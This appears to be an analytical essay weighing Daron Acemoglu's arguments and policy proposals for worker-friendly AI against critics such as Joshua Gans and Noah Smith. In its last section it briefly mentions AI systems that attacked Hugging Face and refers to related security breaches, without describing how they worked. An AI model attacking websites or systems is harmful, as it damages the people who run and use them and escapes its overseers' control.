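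The paper's real tools are harder to classify. Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. By June 2024, almost 80 per cent of American patent examiners had used AI search features, which find related inventions even when the documents use different words. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the patent tool pro-worker, if examiners use the time they save for deeper analysis.

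### Scarce expertise and mass education

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, sees a contradiction in the definition. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, but expanding workers' capabilities makes it less scarce. For example, people who could read did very well when few others could and lost that advantage once schools taught everyone, yet nobody thinks mass education was bad for workers.

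Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial defence, since they call levelling tools ambiguous, not harmful. But they reserve the label "unambiguously pro-worker" for technologies that create only winners, which almost no worthwhile technology does. Suppose a levelling tool cuts the pay of 100 senior technicians from $100,000 to $90,000 and raises the pay of 300 juniors from $60,000 to $70,000. Workers as a group gain $2 million a year and pay becomes more equal, but the tool doesn't qualify because the senior technicians lose.

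The three economists' discussion of ride-hailing has the same difficulty. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. The economists decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, although they accept that the new drivers vastly outnumber those who lost out. Their definition of pro-worker helps identify who might lose from a technology, but Gans is right that it is a poor guide to which technologies deserve support.

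Another objection is that no tool is pro-worker in itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that fertiliser automates no farm work, yet it reduced the demand for farm labour because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work but increased the demand for branches, which helped tellers. Teller jobs declined later, when phones made branches less necessary. Consumer demand matters as much as design in these cases, but design can still rule out some outcomes. For example, the Automator will not make a technician's certificate more valuable, no matter how many flights people book.

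### Whether anyone has chosen worker-friendly technology

Acemoglu and Johnson write of a "menu of technologies", but Noah Smith, reviewing the book for Noahpinion, cannot find one case in it of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for workers' benefit. Nor can he find an engineer or investor who chose to create a technology because it would help workers more.

The book's closest example of this choice is the United Auto Workers' bargaining with General Motors over numerically controlled machines, which cut metal according to coded instructions. The machines required new skills, and the union wanted its members trained to do the work. Smith replies that training only helps workers catch up with the direction innovation has already taken. He is right that the union did not change what engineers invented. But the union could still affect pay, because in the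 task model wages depend on who does the new tasks. A company can have a retrained machinist program the machine or give that job to an office engineer.

The historian David Noble described a choice at the design stage. In the 1940s engineers at General Electric developed a machine tool that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them, so it still depended on the machinist's knowledge. American industry adopted numerical control instead, and Noble argued that managers liked it because it moved control off the shop floor. Numerical control was also better suited to complicated aircraft parts, so power was not the only reason the people entitled to choose rejected the General Electric design.

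Acemoglu and Johnson also praise German and Japanese manufacturers for combining automation with new tasks. Smith answers that Japanese factory wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American wages stagnated. But he adds that pay fell throughout Japan, which suggests a cause outside the factories, such as the long slump after the financial crash of those years. Japanese wages are therefore a poor test of how car makers used robots, though they do show that good practice inside factories cannot protect pay when the whole economy is weak.

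The 2026 paper contains a better answer to Smith. Couriers for a Chinese delivery platform have to phone customers, which put couriers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 the platform's developers built a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in customer reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tended to be more experienced, then outperformed their colleagues. These developers did choose to build something that would help workers, although the platform presumably benefited too.

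Other examples suggest that the choice often lies in how an employer uses a tool. A start-up and a social enterprise in the American Pacific Northwest made an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two systems are technically similar, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for control too. They now describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using existing and emerging technology, not as a distinct technology. This is easier to defend than the idea of a choice between separate inventions, but it also means that a helpful design gives workers little lasting protection.

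### How much work AI can take over

The argument for helping people instead of replacing them is strongest if AI cannot do most jobs alone. Acemoglu put numbers on that belief in 2024. He estimated that AI could do about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate a little under a quarter of that within ten years. The result was 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Fast Company Middle East gives the rest of the sum, in which firms save an average of 14.4 per cent on those tasks:

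**4.6% of tasks × 14.4% cost saving = 0.66% higher productivity**

The figure covers the whole decade and refers to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Acemoglu reduced it to about 0.55 per cent because early experiments mostly tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that automation can bring big productivity gains, but that this is "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed".

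The next month he defended the forecast in an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. It appeared in a new quarterly funded by Microsoft AI, according to The Library Project bookshop's listing, *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he recalls forecasting a rise in GDP of about 1.5 per cent over ten years. This is larger than the productivity gain because higher productivity also encourages investment. He admits that AI models have since advanced far faster than he expected, but argues that companies still lack applications they can easily adopt and that reorganising work takes time. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

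Acemoglu also cites his own use of speech recognition, which he has relied on since injuring his arms in 1997. The software was already about 95 per cent accurate then. He says that consumers gained almost nothing over the next two decades, as the company behind it changed owners repeatedly, and that even a 1 per cent error rate means checking every email. His account fits dictation on personal computers but leaves out phones, where speech recognition spread widely after 2011. The Chinese couriers in his February paper depend on speech recognition.

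*The Economist* attacked Acemoglu's work in August 2026, in an article headed "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". The article criticized his research on institutions and his views on AI, according to Mindel's *Extraordinary Machine* (2026). It also quoted an unnamed economist who accused him of building models to promote failed populist policies, a charge about his motives that has no bearing on whether his calculations are correct. Acemoglu said the article felt like "a hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*.

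The magazine's earlier coverage, as summarised in the machine-written digest *The world this wiki*, raised a more useful objection. The 5 per cent figure rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable, and newer models could change all three inputs to the calculation. If AI could do 40 per cent of the work, and firms automated half of that and saved 30 per cent on it, the same formula would give a productivity gain of 6 per cent, about nine times the original estimate. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

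By December 2026 AI could clearly do more than had been assumed. Agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI the same month. Acemoglu had expected complex reasoning to come later than simple office tasks.

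Results in ordinary work are less impressive. In the July essay that Huxiu published in Chinese, Acemoglu writes that engineers often spend a lot of time debugging AI-written code, and that radiologists struggle to combine their expertise with AI tools. He adds that several studies found no marked productivity gain at most firms that adopted AI. Those studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, and he acknowledges that newer AI may do much better.

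Writing code faster does not by itself produce more finished software. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users, so those tasks become the bottleneck. Mathematics may suit AI better because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas few offices have a comparable way to catch mistakes.

Acemoglu's 5 per cent therefore looks too low as an estimate of what AI can do, but his expectation of slow economic effects has held up better. Narayanan (2026) likewise argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. AI may already be reducing employment for some workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used payroll records to show that employment among young people in occupations such as programming has fallen relative to that of other workers. Acemoglu described him to Fortune (2026)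 as "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI".

### If AI becomes reliable enough to work alone

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation because it makes mistakes. An expert can benefit from a fallible tool, but a system that works alone must be right almost every time. In a September 2026 article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu wrote that he suspects current AI is a "brittle house of cards", increasingly likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replied that AI can be extremely capable and badly distorted at the same time. The recent proofs, together with the security breaches that Acemoglu's article tried to explain, support Gans on this point. Even if AI is brittle today, it could later become much more reliable.

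More reliable AI would remove the main technical reason for keeping people in many jobs. New tasks would not necessarily help workers, because they raise labour's share of income only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. If AI learned new work as quickly as people do, it could take over those tasks as they appeared.

Output could rise enormously, so this would not be so-so automation. But if labour's share of income fell from 70 to 10 per cent, output would have to grow sevenfold for total wages to stay the same. The book's advice to build machines that create work for people would lose much of its force. Its argument about power would matter more, because most people's incomes would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them. Workers whom employers no longer needed could gain little by threatening to strike and would have to rely mainly on their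 votes.

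## The proposed policies and the objections to them

In the last chapter of *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose redirecting technology by changing the prevailing story about progress, building countervailing power, and adopting specific policies. Countervailing power means organised groups, such as unions and civic movements, that can check business and political elites.

Acemoglu and Johnson take their strategy from the American Progressive movement. In 1902 the journalist Ida Tarbell began publishing articles on Standard Oil, which controlled around 90 per cent of the country's oil refineries and pipelines. Her reporting helped turn the public against such companies. Reformers organised and won elections, and the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. A federal income tax, direct election of senators and stronger antitrust law followed within three years.

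Acemoglu and Johnson suggest in *It's time to rechart the course of technology* that large investors could demand to know whether a company's technology will automate work or create new tasks. They doubt that unions can simply return to their old form, since blue-collar production workers made up only about 14 per cent of the American workforce by 2016. They look instead to groups like the Amazon warehouse workers on Staten Island, who won a union election in 2022 without professional organisers, though those workers still had no contract three years later.

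### The comparison with renewable energy

Acemoglu and Johnson's main evidence that a society can redirect technology comes from energy. In the mid-2000s, solar power cost more than twenty times as much as power from fossil fuels. By the time they wrote, the International Renewable Energy Agency put solar at 4 to 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour and fossil fuels at 5 to 15 cents. (The book misstates the unit, which makes the prices ten times too high.)

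Acemoglu and Johnson credit environmental campaigners with making three kinds of policy possible: carbon taxes, subsidies for clean energy, and limits on emissions. Subsidies probably did the most, because most carbon taxes were too low to change much. German demand for solar panels encouraged Chinese manufacturers to expand, with help from their own government. As output grew, the manufacturers learned to cut silicon more thinly, and costs fell. They conclude that China might also follow a Western change of direction in AI. However, Chinese panel manufacturers had European customers, and it is unclear who would pay Chinese developers to make software more worker-friendly.

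In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, Acemoglu and Johnson add the case of HIV. There was little research on treatments in the late 1980s. Activists then won public sympathy and millions of dollars in funding, and by the late 1990s new drugs could slow the disease.

Both cases show that public pressure can change what researchers work on. But researchers could measure carbon emissions and patients' survival, while the effect of software on workers depends on how employers use it. A program that helps managers track performance gives them new abilities, but may also eliminate office jobs and increase surveillance. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge this difference, and several objections to their policies are based on it.

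### The 2023 proposals

Acemoglu and Johnson would subsidise technologies that raise the labour share, as those that create new tasks usually do. They would also give more support to firms that pass on more of their gains as higher wages. The government could also create demand, as the US Army did when it bought 2.3 million doses of penicillin before D-Day. For example, it could fund AI tools for teachers and nurses and promise to use the successful ones in public schools and veterans' hospitals.

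Acemoglu and Johnson decided against a tax on automation because officials cannot reliably tell automation from other uses of software. A tax on obvious cases, such as industrial robots, would miss the algorithms that automate office work. They also want a better balance of technologies, not an end to automation. They would reconsider the tax only if subsidies failed.

Breaking up the largest technology firms would make room for companies with other business models. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that this would not be enough, because an independent Instagram would still make its money from advertising. American courts have so far resisted breaking up these firms. In September 2025 a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found its search monopoly illegal. Two months later another judge rejected the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta,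 Facebook's parent company.

A tax on digital advertising would help services that rely on subscriptions or donations, such as Netflix and Wikipedia, to compete with those that profit from keeping users' attention. Austria introduced a 5 per cent tax on online advertising in 2020.

Another proposal, which originated with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, would give people ownership of their data and require companies to pay for it. Acemoglu and Johnson think this may work better than privacy rules, partly because one person's data reveals information about others. But the same problem weakens data ownership, since a company does not have to pay a person for facts it can infer from data their friends have sold.

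Finally, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to subsidise training. Firms train too little because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. They suggest letting companies deduct training costs from taxable profits, but American firms can already deduct most of these costs as ordinary expenses. A tax credit worth more than the deduction would give firms a stronger incentive to train workers.

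### Taxes on workers and machines

Tax reform avoids the problem of classifying technologies. Acemoglu and Johnson would cut or abolish payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and part of Medicare, and modestly raise taxes on capital. They put the average American tax on labour at about 25 per cent and the tax on equipment and software at less than 5 per cent. Acemoglu's *Written Testimony* (2023) to a Senate committee gives a range of 25 to 30 per cent for labour.

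Federal rates for 2026 still produce a figure in that range. Consider a single worker without children who earns $100,000:

| Tax | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 |
| Worker's payroll tax | $7,650 |
| Worker's income tax | $13,170 |
| **Total** | **$28,470** |

The worker costs the employer $107,650 and takes home $79,180. If a machine can do the same job for $100,000 a year, the employer saves $7,650. Without these taxes, employing the worker at the same take-home pay would cost about $21,000 less than the machine, so taxes can make so-so automation profitable.

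The tax law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made investment in equipment more attractive by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. Under the earlier schedule, firms buying equipment in 2026 could have deducted only 20 per cent immediately and the rest over several years.

Suppose a profitable firm spends $100,000 on a machine that brings in $110,000 a year later and then wears out. At the corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting the machine's price saves $21,000, so the machine costs the firm $79,000. After tax, the firm keeps $86,900 of the proceeds, which is 10 per cent more than $79,000. It would have earned the same 10 per cent with no corporate tax. If it had borrowed the money, it could usually deduct the interest too.

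The 2025 law also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research spending, including software development. Some workers can deduct part of their overtime pay and tips through 2028, but payroll taxes did not change. On balance, Congress moved away from what Acemoglu and Johnson recommend.

But the tax gap between labour and capital is smaller than these examples make it look. Firms have always deducted wages immediately, shareholders pay tax on dividends and capital gains, and payroll taxes entitle workers to a pension and health cover in old age. Payroll taxes also provide about a third of federal revenue, which the government would have to replace if it abolished them. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to ideal rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent and the labour share by less than one percentage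 point. Tax reform looks worthwhile on those estimates, but it would reverse little of the rise in inequality since 1980.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues set out nine policy directions for pro-worker AI. They kept the tax argument, became more cautious about large technology firms, and gave the government's role as a customer more weight:

| Area | 2023 proposals | February 2026 paper |
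|---|---|---|
| Research | Subsidies guided partly by the labour share | Grants for research on how people and AI work together; prize-like competitions |
| Health care and education | AI tools for public schools and veterans' hospitals | Purchasing, regulation and insurance payments across both sectors |
| Government expertise | A federal agency for computing research | A federal division to advise other agencies on AI |
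| Taxes | Lower payroll taxes, higher taxes on capital | Equal marginal taxes on labour, equipment and software |
| Competition | Break-ups and a digital advertising tax | Stricter merger review; action against predatory pricing |
| Data and expertise | People own their data | Legal protection for creators and for employees whose work trains AI |
| Worker voice | New forms of union; limits on surveillance | A formal say over AI; safety rules that could limit surveillance |
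| Licensing | – | Fewer barriers for workers who can do more with AI |

Health care and education are sensible places to start. American governments account for 43 per cent of the country's spending on health care and 92 per cent of its spending on schools, so they already influence what technology hospitals and schools buy. Medicare, for example, could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

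Governments have promoted particular technologies before. A 2009 American law used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, which spread from about 10 per cent of the country's hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. But many doctors complain about the hours they spend filling in these records, so getting a technology adopted does not ensure that it helps workers.

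The competitions would follow the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which offers prizes and lets rival teams try different approaches. Acemoglu and colleagues note that China's industrial policy also relies on intense competition, in which most subsidised firms eventually fail. They are unsure whether so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

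Some governments have already adopted related measures. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. More than half of American states let nurse practitioners treat patients without a doctor's supervision. These measures are not a programme for pro-worker AI, though the nurse practitioner licensing rules would make one easier to carry out.

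### Whether anyone can predict a technology's effects

In his Noahpinion review, Noah Smith doubts that officials can forecast the effects of new technologies well enough to direct the labour-share subsidies. Some of the world's leading experts thought AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists boomed as the new tools arrived. Smith expects economists and officials to forecast no better than engineers. He also fears that American firms would have to wait for officials' decisions while their Chinese rivals went ahead.

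Acemoglu and Johnson reply in the book that policy does not require a perfect forecast. Governments can support many approaches and judge some by what happens after firms adopt them. They also do not propose that officials approve every invention, so Smith exaggerates the delay.

Judging by results is difficult too. In an invented example, a firm produces $100 million in value and pays $60 million in wages. A new tool raises its output to $150 million and its wages to $84 million. If subsidies depended on labour share, the firm would get none, because its share has fallen from 60 to 56 per cent, even though its wage bill has risen by 40 per cent. A struggling competitor whose output falls to $80 million and wages to $56 million would have a labour share of 70 per cent and might qualify. Labour share is a useful measure for the whole economy, but it would be a poor basis for subsidising individual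 firms.

Smith prefers policies that take effect after firms have chosen their technology. He suggests wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, sectoral bargaining (in which unions negotiate pay for a whole industry), and co-determination (which gives workers a role in running companies). With a wage subsidy of $10,000, the worker in the tax example would cost $97,650, so the employer would no longer save money by buying the $100,000 machine. Inventors with any foresight would also have more reason to design tools for people.

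Smith's proposals are closer to Acemoglu and Johnson's own position than he suggests. The lower payroll taxes and higher capital taxes they favour would have much the same effect as his subsidy. They also praise the German system, in which works councils have a say over technology and unions bargain over pay for whole industries. They and Smith disagree mainly over subsidies for particular kinds of AI. Smith has the better argument there, except where the government is itself the customer. A school system, for example, can test whether a tool helps its teachers without predicting how the tool will affect the labour share of the whole economy.

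A reply in Boston Review to an earlier essay by Acemoglu raises the question of whether redistribution could work if AI left 15 or 20 per cent of people without jobs. It probably could, since most people would still be working and paying taxes, but those without jobs would need enough political power to secure it.

### Whether the market is failing

Economists usually justify intervention by identifying a market failure, in which private choices produce a bad result overall. Pollution is the standard example, because polluters do not pay for the harm they do. Gans complains that Acemoglu and colleagues never establish a comparable failure in AI and instead offer a "laundry list" of policies they like.

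They do offer an explanation, starting with employers. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a firm depends on their knowledge. A manager may automate their work to capture that extra pay, even if the firm becomes less productive. Suppose a firm produces $100 million and pays its staff $60 million. A new system cuts output to $95 million but lets the firm replace them with the same number of less skilled people for $50 million. Leaving aside the cost of the system, profit rises from $40 million to $45 million. Research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggests that firms do target such highly paid tasks for automation.

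Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. Leading AI firms already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups often design products to sell to those firms or to attract a takeover. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, especially the field's pursuit of machines that surpass people.

Gans is too dismissive, because several of the policies address these problems. Antitrust action could weaken dominant firms' influence over start-ups, and research grants could fund work that those firms neglect. But it is hard to see how government expertise corrects a bias towards automation. Looser licensing would help nurses partly at doctors' expense, so it fails the paper's strict test of being unambiguously pro-worker.

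The size of the problem is also unknown. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their view that firms are neglecting pro-worker AI as an "informal assessment". A government can base a carbon tax on estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the damage from automating a task.

### Markets, owners and the state

An economic historian reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that markets select technologies better than governments do. High profits attract competitors, who bring down prices. Department store founders made fortunes until suburban malls took their customers, and Amazon then challenged the malls. The reviewer credits this process with most of a 3,000 per cent improvement in living standards over two centuries and asks how officials could know which direction to choose. Reason (2023) adds that earlier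 planners blocked the expansion of nuclear power.

Acemoglu and Johnson agree that government should not be the "nerve center of innovation". They want it to favour broad classes of technology, such as clean energy, and leave the designs to private firms. Their penicillin example shows that public demand can speed up a valuable invention, and the nuclear example is a good reason to prefer subsidies to bans. The Cato reviewer is right that competition spreads gains to consumers, but lower prices do not guarantee higher wages for workers replaced by machines. Acemoglu and Johnson also mention the racism and eugenics of the Progressive movement, which the review wrongly says they ignore.

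Critics on the left think the proposals leave too much power with owners. In *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (Jacobin, 2026), Alberto Garzón defends Acemoglu against hostile coverage but finds his proposals "all too vague". In *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), also in Jacobin, Gerard Di Trolio reviews Acemoglu's latest book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, and wants a fuller account of class and worker organisation. In *工人阶级自由主义* (2026), an essay on the same book for the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, Wang Yilin argues that workers won their rights through struggle and bargaining power, so public deliberation will not be enough.

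Wang's argument is less damaging to *Power and Progress*, which treats strikes, unions and campaigns for the vote as central. It applies better to the February 2026 paper, whose brief passage on worker voice recommends new institutions without specifying their powers. The paper also gives no tax rates. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu would rather debate corporate power and monopoly than capitalism as such.

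The economist Dean Baker has long argued that patents and copyrights are monopolies granted by governments, so the fortunes they produce result from law as well as technology. This matters for the proposal to protect workers' expertise because American employers usually own the copyright in what their staff create at work. Stronger copyright alone could therefore enrich the employers. Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to own their capabilities and creative output, which would require changing who holds the rights.

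### Who should decide

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI, and Gans published them with his replies. Acemoglu objected to the idea that AI will transform every part of life but citizens should leave its direction to experts. "If something will shape our future in a democratic society," he wrote, "then its direction is for democratic institutions to decide."

He considered four arguments for leaving the decisions to experts: politics is too polarised, AI is too complicated for most voters, competition will discipline the companies, and their leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing, and replied that large challenges sometimes bring polarised societies together. *Power and Progress* argues that people do not need to be AI experts to have a say in what the technology is for.

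Taiwan provides a small-scale example. Audrey Tang, a programmer and activist who became a government minister in 2016, built online tools for public consultation that helped the government settle rules for Uber and liquor sales. Those questions were narrow, while the direction of AI involves thousands of decisions inside private companies. Voters could more realistically set goals for public spending and limits on surveillance than choose how engineers train a model.

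Gans accepts part of Acemoglu's concern. He notes that people always choose what an AI system aims for, so staff at AI companies impose their judgement on everyone who uses it. But he rejects Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, which would restrict where people can use it rather than rely on training to control its behaviour. Gans says this would treat AI more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool, discourage experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few organisations. He admits a personal interest, because he thinks strict rules would have prevented his own AI teaching start-up.

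Gans would let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with human failings. This approach is reasonable for an AI teaching assistant, whose mistakes a lecturer can correct. It is riskier for systems like those that attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because the damage may spread before anyone notices. Limits based on possible harm would answer much of Gans's objection. Broader limits would also hinder Acemoglu's plans, since finding out which tools help nurses, teachers and electricians will take many experiments.
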